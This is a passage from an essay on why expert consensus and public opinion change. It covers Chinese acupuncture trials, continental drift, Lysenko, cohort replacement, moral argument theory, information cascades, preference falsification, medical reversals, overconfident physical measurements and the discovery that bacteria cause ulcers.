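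Vickers and colleagues suggest publication bias as an explanation, in which researchers or journals leave unsuccessful trials unpublished. If Chinese researchers sent mainly their successes to journals that Medline covered, the database might have missed the failures. Poorly run trials could produce the same pattern. A doctor who knows which patients received the treatment, and expects it to work, may judge those patients to be doing better. English journals are also biased towards successes, so their 75 per cent does not measure how many treatments work. The trials are also old, so they are not a sound basis for judging Chinese research today.

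Defenders of the Chinese results reply that acupuncture succeeds in China because experts perform it properly there. Jackson (2015), in *Comment on "Analysis and Thoughts about the Negative Results"*, attributes this view to Liu and colleagues, who criticised foreign trials for departing from traditional practice. The reply is reasonable up to a point, since we would learn little about surgery from a trial in which it was performed badly, and the same could be true of acupuncture.

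But greater skill with needles can't explain why 99 per cent of Chinese trials of other treatments succeeded, or why Russian researchers had almost the same rate. Even with skilled practitioners, some trials would fail by chance. Jackson argues that bias is the better explanation, and that acupuncture stops beating placebo when researchers use good methods. But one trial Jackson discusses, a double-blind comparison with sham needles, found a short-term benefit for tinnitus, and Jackson can only suggest that patients may have worked out which treatment they were getting. The case that the Chinese literature is flawed is stronger than the case that acupuncture never works, and the literature could be flawed even if acupuncture sometimes works.

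A Chinese doctor who read only Chinese trials in those years would have had good reason to trust acupuncture, while an English doctor who read different papers might have had reason to doubt it.

### Geologists and the moving continents

Experts in different countries can also disagree even when they have much the same evidence. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coasts of Africa and South America, and to fossils of the same land plants and freshwater reptiles on both sides of the Atlantic. Rocks of the same age in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia also showed traces of ice sheets, which were easier to explain if these places had once been together near the South Pole.

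A large majority of American geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, and many treated it with contempt at a symposium in New York in 1926. Geologists elsewhere were more receptive. Alexander du Toit in South Africa spent decades gathering evidence for drift, and the Swiss geologist Émile Argand used it to explain how mountain ranges formed. Many British geologists disagreed with Wegener but thought the question was open. Nobody polled any of these groups, and there were exceptions everywhere. Reginald Daly at Harvard accepted a form of drift, while the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys was among its fiercest opponents.

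In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes disputes the usual explanation for the rejection, which is that Wegener could not say what force moved the continents. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed in the late 1920s that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust moved them, and this resembles the mechanism geologists accept today. Geologists had also accepted that ice ages had occurred long before they agreed on the cause. And if the lack of a mechanism had been decisive, it should have mattered equally to geologists in South Africa and the United States.

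Oreskes looks instead at how American geologists worked. They had learned to consider several hypotheses at once and to build theory slowly from observation, so Wegener seemed to them like an advocate who had made up his mind and then looked for support. American surveyors had also adopted a model of the crust to interpret their gravity measurements. In that model, mountains stand high because their rock is light, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that moving continents had crumpled and thickened the crust. The model worked well for surveying, and the Americans had a great deal to lose by giving it up, more than British scientists did.

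This explanation makes the American consensus look less foolish, because the habits that led to it were mostly good, but the consensus was still wrong. A geology student in the 1930s would have learned a different view of continental drift in Cape Town than at Yale, for reasons that had little to do with the geological evidence.

Evidence from new instruments overturned the consensus against continental drift. Many rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, and in the 1950s British researchers used this to work out where the continents had been. Rocks from Europe and North America gave different histories of the magnetic pole's position, which matched if the Atlantic had once been closed. Most American geologists were still unconvinced. Then in 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge argued that if new seafloor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads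 outwards, it should carry the same pattern of magnetic stripes on both sides. By 1966 American researchers had measurements from the South Pacific in which the two sides matched almost perfectly. Some of the scientists who read those charts had opposed drift until then, and most American geologists changed their minds within a few years.

Since the 1980s, scientists have used radio telescopes and satellites to measure the continents' movement directly. Europe and North America are separating by about two centimetres a year. Neither side had this independent evidence in 1926, and it supports the minority at the New York symposium. In the 2024 quiz, even in Romania, which ranked lowest in the European Union, 64 per cent of respondents agreed with that minority.

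### Genetics by decree

In the Soviet Union, the state decided what biologists should say about heredity. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, became famous in the late 1920s for soaking and chilling seeds so that farmers could sow winter wheat in spring. He later claimed that plants pass on changes they acquire from their surroundings, and he rejected the theory that traits are inherited through genes. He promised better crops within a few years, while geneticists said that breeding would take much longer. David Joravsky argues in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) that these promises, made during an agricultural crisis, mattered more to Soviet leaders than any fit between Lysenko's biology and Marxism.

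The Soviet Union had some of the world's best geneticists, and many of them resisted Lysenko. In 1940 the secret police arrested the most prominent, Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943. The public argument ended in August 1948 at a meeting of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences. Several biologists defended genetics there, but on the last day Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the defenders then took back what they had said. Officials later dismissed geneticists, closed their laboratories and removed the subject from textbooks.

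In 1949, the published opinions of Soviet biologists were nearly unanimous, while most biologists abroad held the opposite view. This was probably not an expert consensus, because many of the Soviet biologists were only saying what was safe. Even an outsider who knew no biology could have suspected preference falsification, because the three defenders had reversed their views within days after learning nothing new except the Central Committee's position.

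Growing foreign evidence for genes, including the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, was not enough to remove Lysenko, and politics played a larger part in his fall. Stalin died in 1953, and in 1955 about 300 Soviet scientists signed a letter to the Central Committee attacking Lysenko, which showed how much disagreement the official view had hidden. Physicists, whom the government needed for its weapons, sheltered some genetics research in their own institutes. But Lysenko won the support of the next leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and kept much of his power until Khrushchev fell in October 1964.

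Lysenko lost his post as head of the Institute of Genetics the following year. An official commission then inspected his experimental farm, where he claimed to have found a way to breed cows that gave richer milk. It concluded that the farm's own records did not support the claim.

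## Why do widely held beliefs change?

American geologists accepted continental drift because of new measurements. Soviet officials dropped Lysenko, who rejected the existence of genes, largely because his patron, Khrushchev, had fallen from power. Opinion moved towards the truth both times, but only the geologists' change of mind is evidence that the new view was true. Their measurements would have been different if the continents had not moved, while Khrushchev would probably have fallen even if Lysenko had been right.

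Most changes in public opinion have less visible causes. People die, argue, copy one another and hide what they think, and any of these can reverse a majority. For each cause, we can ask whether it would have spread the belief even if the belief were false.

### Cohort replacement

Opinion in a country can change even if no adult there changes their mind. Suppose 20 per cent of today's adults approve of something, 70 per cent of those who reach adulthood over the next forty years approve of it, and everyone keeps the same view throughout adult life. Suppose also that these new adults make up 60 per cent of the adult population after forty years. They contribute 0.6 × 70 = 42 percentage points to overall approval. The remaining 40 per cent still approve at the old rate and contribute 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, so approval has risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

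To find out how often adults change their minds, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly. The General Social Survey did this between 2006 and 2014 with three groups of Americans, interviewing each group three times at intervals of about two years. Suppose a woman opposes the death penalty in her first interview and favours it in her second. If she has really changed her mind, her third answer will probably match the second. If she misread the question or was angry about a crime in that week's news, she will probably go back to her first answer. Researchers can tell these two kinds of change apart across a whole sample, though one person's answers prove little.

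Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a statistical version of this test to 183 questions. Most of the questions went to all three groups, giving 536 sets of answers. In 71 per cent of these, a settled disposition (a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way) with temporary departures from it explained the answers better. Active updating explained them better in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions showed updating in every group, and they were about whether people read a newspaper, went to bars and had a gun at home, not about opinions. The gun result is a good sign for the method, since a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

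Adults may still change their opinions. Each group's interviews covered only about four years, and Vaisey and Kiley point out that a limited sample can miss rare changes. Even rare changes can add up over decades. If 1 per cent of a policy's remaining opponents began to support it each year, and nobody moved the other way, a third of the original opponents would have switched after forty years. Vaisey and Kiley had also tested these questions earlier with a different method and found signs of updating in about 60 per cent of them, though most of those signs were weak.

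Some beliefs change too fast for replacement alone to explain. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 to 71 per cent in 26 years. At the rate in the example above, 39 per cent of adults would be new after that time. Even if every new adult had been in favour and every original supporter had still been alive, replacement could have raised support only to 66 per cent, so many adults must have changed their minds.

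In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey studied which opinions change because people change their minds and which change because younger generations replace older ones. They predicted people's answers to 56 questions, asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, first from year of birth alone and then from year of birth and survey year. If adding the survey year barely improves the predictions, people born at the same time have kept roughly the same average opinion, and any trend comes from generational replacement. They also asked 802 people how hard their compatriots would find it to discuss each question.

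Generational replacement explained more of the change on subjects that people found hard to discuss, which in most countries included abortion, euthanasia and suicide. The effect was modest, and beliefs about these subjects did not clearly change more than others overall. People may hold such beliefs too deeply to revise them, or may discuss them so rarely that they never hear a reason to, and the data fit both explanations.

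Attitudes to homosexuality changed both because younger generations replaced older ones and because people within generations changed their views. In the United States, year of birth alone accounted for about two-thirds of the variation that the full model could explain, while in Sweden the two processes contributed about equally. Confidence in institutions changed mostly within generations. In Argentina, for instance, confidence in the courts shifted around the time of the trials of the former military dictatorship, which adults of every age could follow in the news.

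Generational replacement does not by itself make beliefs more accurate. With a few exceptions, such as beliefs about smoking, people who are wrong die no sooner than people who are right. Whether replacement favors the truth therefore depends on how young people form their opinions. American students in 1975 learned continental drift because of evidence, while Soviet students in 1950 learned Lysenko's biology because of politics. Both groups would have carried what they learned into the adult population as they replaced their elders. If most beliefs settle early in life, a generation that learned an error at school may also keep it for decades after schools have corrected it.

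### Argument

People also persuade one another. Researchers in Sweden have developed a theory of how this changes moral opinions, called moral argument theory. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) divides moral arguments into two groups. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal to conservatives but hardly at all to liberals. On most issues, one side is easier to defend with the first kind of argument, and the researchers call this the argument advantage. Support for gay marriage has the advantage because people usually defend gay marriage by appealing to fairness and liberty, and oppose it by appealing to purity and authority.

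Imagine 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, with each group evenly split on an issue. Everyone hears one argument from a randomly chosen person, so in each group, 250 people on each side hear an argument for the opposite side. Conservatives find both sides' arguments equally convincing, and 10 per cent of those who hear the opposite side switch, so 25 move in each direction and the split stays even. Liberals switch towards the advantaged opinion at the same rate, but only 4 per cent switch away from it, so it gains 25 liberals and loses 10, a net gain of 15. In the next round, slightly more than half of the arguments that conservatives hear favour the advantaged opinion, so they start to drift towards it too, and the trend continues without any new arguments.

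The researchers measure the advantage by showing people a list of general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", and asking which ones could support each side of an issue, including the side they reject. Liberals and conservatives largely agree on the answers. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022), the correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.92 across 27 issues.

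The theory's predictions were highly accurate for 44 years of American polls on moral issues and fairly accurate worldwide. Strimling and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between the argument advantage and the rate of opinion change across 33 issues, using survey data from 94 societies. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest. The clearest failure was equal rights for legal immigrants, which had a large advantage but lost support. The researchers suggest that rising migration gave people new concerns that the theory doesn't account for.

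A forecast is a harder test than an explanation of past trends. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, recorded their predictions before the next General Social Survey came out. They got the direction right on 68 per cent of 60 questions, where guessing would get half. They had more trouble predicting the size of the changes. Their mean squared error was 29.7, compared with 32.7 for a forecast of no change, and extending past trends did as well as their forecast. The pandemic made prediction harder, since it had forced the survey online and the response rate had dropped from 60 to 17 per cent. Accuracy improved when the researchers left out 14 questions related to the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, but they had not planned this exclusion in advance.

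These correlations don't show that arguments caused the change. Eriksson and colleagues found that the opinion with the advantage was also the more liberal one on 90 of 108 issues. Anything that makes a society more liberal, such as growing wealth, would therefore produce much the same pattern. Strimling and colleagues reply that no rival theory has yet predicted which issues will change fastest.

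Jansson and Strimling (2025) provide more direct, experimental evidence in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. They asked 375 Americans about their values and their positions on nine issues, including military spending and same-sex marriage, then gave them short arguments to read. Arguments based on care and fairness shifted the views of both liberals and conservatives, while those based on loyalty, authority and respect for tradition shifted only conservatives' views. Earlier experiments of this kind had mixed results, so this finding is not conclusive.

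This theory can be reconciled with Vaisey and Kiley's evidence that adults seldom change their minds for good. The theory requires only that people occasionally change their minds permanently, too rarely for a four-year study to detect, and some of these changes may happen before people are old enough to be surveyed.

Even if the theory is correct and gay marriage gained support because the arguments for it were more persuasive, this doesn't show that the arguments were right. In the model, support grows because some people don't respond to arguments from authority and purity, and it would grow in the same way whether they are wise to ignore those arguments or are missing something important. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Jansson compares values to filters that let through the arguments that fit them. Such a filter favours correct conclusions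 only if the values are correct, and people who disagree about gay marriage often disagree about those values too.

How persuasive a conclusion is can also depend on how someone argues for it. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* describes a study from the 2016 US election in which conservatives read a message opposing Donald Trump. Those whose message appealed to loyalty supported him less afterwards than those whose message appealed to fairness, although his fitness for office was the same in both cases.

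An argument's success is better evidence for its conclusion when the audience can learn the facts, because the argument is then more likely to fail if the conclusion is false. People who argued in 1954 that smoking caused lung cancer won more support as researchers counted the deaths, and they would probably have lost support if smokers had lived as long as everyone else.

### Imitation

People can also change their minds by watching others, without hearing any argument. This is often sensible. Someone who moves to a village and sees all the neighbours boiling their water has a good reason to boil it too.

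*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how people who imitate others for good reasons can still all end up wrong. In an informational cascade, people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

Imagine farmers who decide, one after another, whether to plant a new seed or keep the old one. Before any trials, each seed is equally likely to be the better one. Every farmer runs a small private trial that identifies the better seed 60 per cent of the time, and sees what earlier farmers planted but not their trial results. Suppose the new seed is better.

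The first farmer follows her own trial, so the second can work out what it showed. If his trial agrees with hers, he plants the same seed. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. The first two farmers can therefore end up in three ways:

- Both plant the new seed, with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48.
- Both keep the old seed, with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28.
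- They choose differently, with probability 0.24.

Suppose the first two farmers have planted the new seed, but the third farmer's trial favours the old one. She knows that two such choices have a probability of 0.48 if the new seed is better and 0.28 if it is worse, so their choices give odds of 12 to 7 in its favour. Her own trial gives odds of 3 to 2 against it. The combined odds are 8 to 7 in favour, so she plants the new seed despite her own result. The fourth farmer realises that she would have planted it whatever her trial showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. That leaves him with the same two choices to go on as she had, so he also plants the new seed whatever his own trial shows, as does everyone after him.

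If the first two farmers both keep the old seed, everyone after them keeps it for the same reason. If they choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third farmer is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore settles on the wrong seed with probability 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37 per cent. A farmer who ignored the neighbours and relied on a single trial would be wrong 40 per cent of the time, so agreement among a thousand farmers is hardly more reliable than one farmer's trial. If 101 farmers had shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

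Agreement also comes quickly. After ten farmers, the chance that no cascade has started is less than one in a thousand. If a respected leader goes first, one can start immediately. Suppose the first farmer's trials are right 61 per cent of the time and everyone else's 60 per cent. The second farmer will always copy the first, and the whole village will be right 61 per cent of the time. Later farmers would do better if the first were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second would then rely on his own trial and his choice would give them more information.

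A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on the evidence of only a few people. Suppose an agronomist publishes one trial that favours the old seed and is slightly less accurate than a farmer's own. The next farmer then has a reason to go by her own trial again, even if a million people have already planted the new seed. Regular publication can make imitation much more reliable. When each trial is right 75 per cent of the time and nobody publishes results, a cascade is right 81 per cent of the time. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' calculations, this rises to 98 per cent with an average of ten published results for every thousand people.

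The model depends on people seeing what others choose but not why, and on their having only two options. Real farmers can ask their neighbours how the harvest went. If they can also choose how much of each seed to plant, their choices reveal more of what they know, and the group will generally reach the right answer. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, reviews thirty years of later research and concludes that learning from others can combine information efficiently or stop people from learning altogether.

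It is hard to show that an actual change of opinion was a cascade. The 1992 paper describes a possible case from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old variety. None used it in 1945, 60 per cent did in 1947, and only 3 per cent did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The growers may have copied one another both when they adopted the corn and when they abandoned it. But anyone who ate it could also have decided independently that it tasted bad, which would explain the reversal without a cascade.

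### Pressure

People in a cascade mostly believe what their choices suggest, but people under social pressure may not. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's views under such pressure, to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who lead them.

In Kuran's model, people deciding which side to support in public weigh their reputation against their integrity. Each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow as more people join, but people also dislike saying what they don't believe. Their hopes for the country hardly affect the decision, because one person's support won't determine who governs. Everyone therefore has a tipping point, the number of open opponents at which joining them becomes more attractive than staying loyal to the government. The more someone privately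 dislikes the government, the lower that number is.

The opinions people express can reverse while their private opinions hardly change. Suppose all 100 people in a village privately want to be rid of their headman, but each will criticise him openly only after enough others have. The two boldest each need one other critic, the third boldest needs two, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the most timid, who needs ninety-nine. Nobody speaks, so a visitor would think the headman had unanimous support. Then one of the two boldest quarrels with him and criticises him anyway. The other joins in, which is enough for the third, and by evening all 100 are openly against him.

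If the second villager had waited for two critics before joining in, instead of one, the quarrel would have produced a single critic and no revolt. Even the villagers couldn't tell these two cases apart beforehand, because nobody knows how many critics each of the others is waiting for.

Kuran's historical cases fit this pattern. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he went into exile. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, privately told associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. In early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older people like himself would not live to see the revolution in Russia.

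We would expect such surprises if most opponents were hiding their views, but the surprises don't prove that they were. Some Iranians may have turned against the Shah only during the protests. To find out, a historian would need a record of private opinion from before the revolution, when people had good reason not to reveal what they thought.

Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that conformity enforced by punishment usually becomes more rigid as more people conform, while a cascade stays fragile however many people join it. In their view, a small event will overturn an enforced opinion only if people happen to be close to their tipping points, as the villagers were. The kind of news that changes opinion may also help to identify why people conformed. Farmers in a cascade reconsider when they learn something about the seed, while the villagers turned on the headman because they learned something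 about one another.

Pressure to conform can protect true beliefs as easily as false ones. It also stops people from sharing evidence against the official view, as it did with many Soviet biologists, so people who would have listened don't hear it. When the pressure lifts, people reveal what they privately believed, which may also be wrong. The new public opinion may be insincere too. As the Shah's defeat became more likely, many of his supporters went over to Khomeini's side, and some of them were probably then hiding their real views.

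### Telling the causes apart

A change of opinion can have more than one of these causes. The table shows what evidence would point to each cause and how far that cause would favour a true belief over a false one.

| Cause of change | Trace in the data | Link to truth |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort replacement | The national average moves slowly while each generation's average stays about the same | None of its own; depends on why the young came to believe something different |
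| Active updating after events or new evidence | All generations move at about the same time, and individuals keep their new answers | Strong if people learned facts that bear on the question |
| Moral argument | A long trend in one direction, with liberals ahead of conservatives, and faster change where the argument advantage is larger | Depends on whether the values that make the arguments persuasive are correct |
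| Information cascade | People copy earlier choices against their own evidence, and a small piece of public information can reverse many choices | Weak unless people share their evidence; 63 per cent right in the example, compared with 60 per cent for one person |
| Preference falsification | Anonymous answers differ from public ones, and public opinion can collapse with little new evidence about the question | None of its own; keeps contrary evidence out of public discussion |

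## How often is expert consensus overturned?

Of the causes of change, new evidence is the most closely linked to truth, and its effects are easiest to count in medicine. Doctors agree on thousands of treatments, and researchers can test many of them with randomized trials. They assign patients by chance to the treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an older therapy, so that the two groups should otherwise be alike. If the treated patients do no better, the treatment probably doesn't work. The trial is therefore an independent check on medical opinion. A *medical reversal* occurs when a better study finds that an established practice doesn't work or is worse than what it replaced.

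### Trials of established treatments

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 981 tested something new and 363 tested something doctors already did. Among those 363 articles, 146 (40.2 per cent) reversed the practice, 138 (38.0 per cent) reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

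Some of the same researchers later extended the search to two more journals, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, and to articles published up to 2017, this time counting only randomized trials. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2019) found 3,017 trials of medical practices. Of the 1,644 that tested established practices, 396, or about 24 per cent, were reversals. In one of the reversals, people trying to lose weight lost less with a wearable activity tracker than without one.

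### Why neither figure is medicine's error rate

The 363 practices in the first study were not a random sample, because researchers tend to test the practices they doubt. The study therefore does not support the claim by Advisory Board (2013), a healthcare research company, that it showed about 40 per cent of current medical practices may be ineffective.

Trials can overstate the share of medical practices that are useless if researchers are more likely to test practices that look suspicious. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, 100 of them useless, and researchers test 40 of the useless ones and 60 of the 900 that work. Even if every trial gives the right answer, 40 per cent of the trials will be reversals, although only 10 per cent of all the practices are useless. Trials can also understate the share, because nobody will test a useless treatment if doctors are so sure of it that they think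 it unethical to withhold it from anyone.

Prasad and colleagues' figures suggest that journals' choices about what to publish affect how often established practices appear to fail. In 756 of the 981 articles on new practices (77 per cent), the new practice did better than the standard one. Every established practice was once new, so it is odd that new practices do so well in trials and old ones so badly. This may be partly because doctors adopted many old practices without a trial. But journals also prefer successes when a treatment is new, and find failures more newsworthy when it is widely used. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices may have affected their list.

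A later trial can also be wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked 415 apparent reversals against systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question. The reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and contradicted 19, which the researchers dropped. The other 187 had either an inconclusive review or none. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the share from 24 to 13 per cent. Many of the trials also only failed to find a benefit, and a trial can miss a real benefit by chance.

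Many of these practices were probably never consensus beliefs. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called a practice established if doctors or patients regularly used it outside research, even if it wasn't widespread. A treatment that a tenth of doctors prescribe could qualify, and if it failed, we would learn little about what the other doctors believed.

### From one guideline to the next

A better method is to start with a full list of expert recommendations and check what became of each one. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) did this for the guidelines of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association. They took all 619 of the strongest recommendations, those saying that doctors should use a treatment or procedure, from 11 guidelines published between 1998 and 2007, and looked for each one in the next version of its guideline.

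The committees kept 80.0 per cent of the recommendations, downgraded or reversed 9.2 per cent and left out 10.8 per cent. They kept more of the recommendations that had stronger evidence: 90.5 per cent of those supported by several randomized trials, 81.0 per cent of those supported by one trial or by observational studies, and 73.7 per cent of those supported only by opinion. According to NEJM's *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014), most of the losses in the best-supported group were omissions, and the committees downgraded or reversed only 3.8 per cent of the recommendations in that group.

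The share of recommendations kept ranged from 15 to 94 per cent across guidelines, though the lowest figure is based on very few recommendations. After Neuman and colleagues adjusted for these differences between guidelines, recommendations based on a single trial or observational evidence were not clearly more likely to be kept than those based on opinion. For both groups, the odds of not being kept were more than three times as high as for recommendations based on several trials.

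These figures measure how often experts changed their advice, not how often they were wrong, since a committee could have kept a mistake or dropped good advice. Penn Today, the news site of Neuman's university, reports that new research seldom seemed to be the reason for a downgrade, and that the experts had often apparently read the old research differently. A downgrade may mean only that doctors should now consider a treatment they previously had to give. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* is stricter, counting a reversal only when a guideline's new version advises against what the old one advised and puts nothing in its place. By that standard, the reversal rate in cardiology would be at most 9.2 per cent and probably much lower.

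A single revision also tests a recommendation over only a few years. *Updated recommendations*, a study of nine guidelines from NICE, the body that advises England's health service, found a median of 7.2 years between versions. A recommendation that lasts that long could still be overturned later.

### Physical constants

Physicists publish an estimate of how far off each measurement might be, so others can later check both the measurement and the physicists' confidence in it. If these estimates are right, a range meant to contain the true value 98 per cent of the time will miss it 2 per cent of the time.

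*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compared old measurements of physical constants with later ones and found that the old uncertainty ranges were too narrow. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7 per cent of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98 per cent ranges, when only about 2 per cent should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14.

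Measurements of the speed of light show how this can happen. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes how the American physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence in 1942 and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. In 1957 an international body adopted a value of 299,792.5, which differed from Birge's by about four times his stated uncertainty. Yet Birge had relied on eight results from six investigators using four different methods, and these results agreed twice as well as their stated errors implied they should.

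Birge later suggested an explanation. A new apparatus has many faults, and an experimenter who gets a strange result looks for them, but stops once the result comes close to the accepted value, even if other faults remain. This is part of why each experiment seems to confirm the accepted value.

Engineers exposed the error while working on another problem. During the Second World War, the British and Americans guided aircraft by timing radio signals, and the accepted speed of light gave distances that were slightly wrong. Carl Aslakson, an American surveyor, checked his equipment and calculations for other causes, then used distances measured on the ground to calculate the speed of light as 299,792.4 kilometres per second. The ground surveys were an independent check because they didn't rely on the speed of light.

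Physicists can also agree too closely when they know from theory what result to expect. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, describes the one exception to the overconfidence that Henrion and Fischhoff found. It involved measurements of the ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. This ratio should equal one if all the instruments are properly calibrated. Given their stated errors, the results had a 1 in 200 chance of falling so close to one.

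*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a much larger study, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and found the same overconfidence in medicine and physics. Two measurements of the same quantity should differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty about 5 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 16 per cent in particle physics, 18 per cent in medicine and 22 per cent for a small set of physical constants. When laboratories measured the same object or sample without knowing the expected answer or one another's results, it was 35 per cent. Researchers' expectations may therefore make published results in other fields look more consistent than they are.

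Bailey found little sign that researchers had become better at judging their own errors since 2000, except in one branch of particle physics. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars (2024)* makes a similar point about measurements of how fast the universe is expanding. Astronomers in the 1970s presumably trusted their error estimates as much as astronomers do today, but later work showed the estimates were too small. The failures here are modest, though philosophers have used past failures to argue against present science in general. Birge's value for the speed of light, for example, was wrong by less than 0.01 per cent, which matters to a surveyor but not to most people who use the number.

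Physicists have an advantage over medical researchers in correcting errors. In nuclear and particle physics, uncertainty halves about every 15 years, so a better measurement will usually settle a doubtful result. A new medical study is typically less precise than the best earlier one, because halving the uncertainty can take four times as many patients.

### The cause of stomach ulcers

Until the 1980s, gastroenterologists agreed that acid caused peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper small intestine. Many thought that stress or heredity made some people more vulnerable. The evidence for acid's role was good. Ulcers were very rare in people whose stomachs made no acid, and cimetidine, an acid-reducing drug introduced in the 1970s, healed most ulcers within weeks. But the ulcers usually came back after patients stopped taking it, so many patients took it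 for years.

Most doctors also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. In 1940, two American doctors found spiral bacteria in more than a third of the stomach specimens they examined. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked at samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, probably because he used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. After this large study, few people pursued the question for the next 25 years.

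In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in a sample from an inflamed stomach, and later found them in many others. He and Barry Marshall, a young doctor at the same hospital, examined 100 patients in 1982. They found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers and in most of those with stomach ulcers. They announced the discovery in 1983 and published the full study in 1984. Australia's gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's paper for its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 submissions.

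There were good reasons for doubt at that point. Many people without ulcers also carried the bacteria, which might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, and his stomach became inflamed within days. This suggested that they could harm a healthy stomach, but he was only one person and he didn't get an ulcer.

A stronger test was to kill the bacteria and see whether the ulcers came back. Marshall, Warren and their colleagues reported a trial of 100 patients with duodenal ulcers in 1988. After healing, ulcers returned within a year in 21 per cent of the patients cleared of the bacteria and 84 per cent of those still infected. The trial assigned drugs at random, but this comparison grouped patients by whether the infection had cleared, so it was not fully randomized. In 1992 a team in Houston reported a trial that avoided this problem.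 It randomly assigned patients to take an acid-reducing drug either alone or with treatment against the bacteria. Duodenal ulcers returned within a year in 95 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second. An Austrian trial in 1993 had a similar result.

In February 1994, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacteria. This was eleven years after the first announcement but only two years after the Houston trial. As with continental drift, a minority had suggestive evidence years before anyone had evidence that could convince most doubters. Money may also have slowed acceptance, because acid-reducing drugs were among the best-selling medicines in the world and their makers had little reason to pay for trials of a cheap cure.

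Part of the old consensus survived. Acid does help to cause ulcers. Most people with the bacteria never get an ulcer, and painkillers such as aspirin and ibuprofen cause many of the ulcers that the bacteria don't. Doctors still prescribe acid-reducing drugs along with the antibiotics. A count of guideline recommendations like Neuman and colleagues' might have classed prescribing these drugs as advice that lasted, even though experts had changed their minds about what caused the disease.

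### Which beliefs lasted

The cardiology recommendations that lasted best had several randomized trials behind them. This may be partly because committees are less likely to reopen questions that trials seem to have settled, but repeated trials also make it less likely that chance or one team's mistake produced the result. In some areas, few recommendations have such support. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that only 3 to 9 per cent had the highest grade of evidence in the weakest areas, which included heart rhythm disorders.

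A famous belief about heart rhythm also turned out to be wrong. People who have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many cardiologists prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. But in a randomized trial reported in full in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The cardiologists were right that the extra beats were a sign of danger and that the drugs suppressed them, but wrong to infer that patients would live longer. Gastroenterologists made a similar mistake when they inferred from the success of acid-reducing drugs that they knew the main cause of ulcers.

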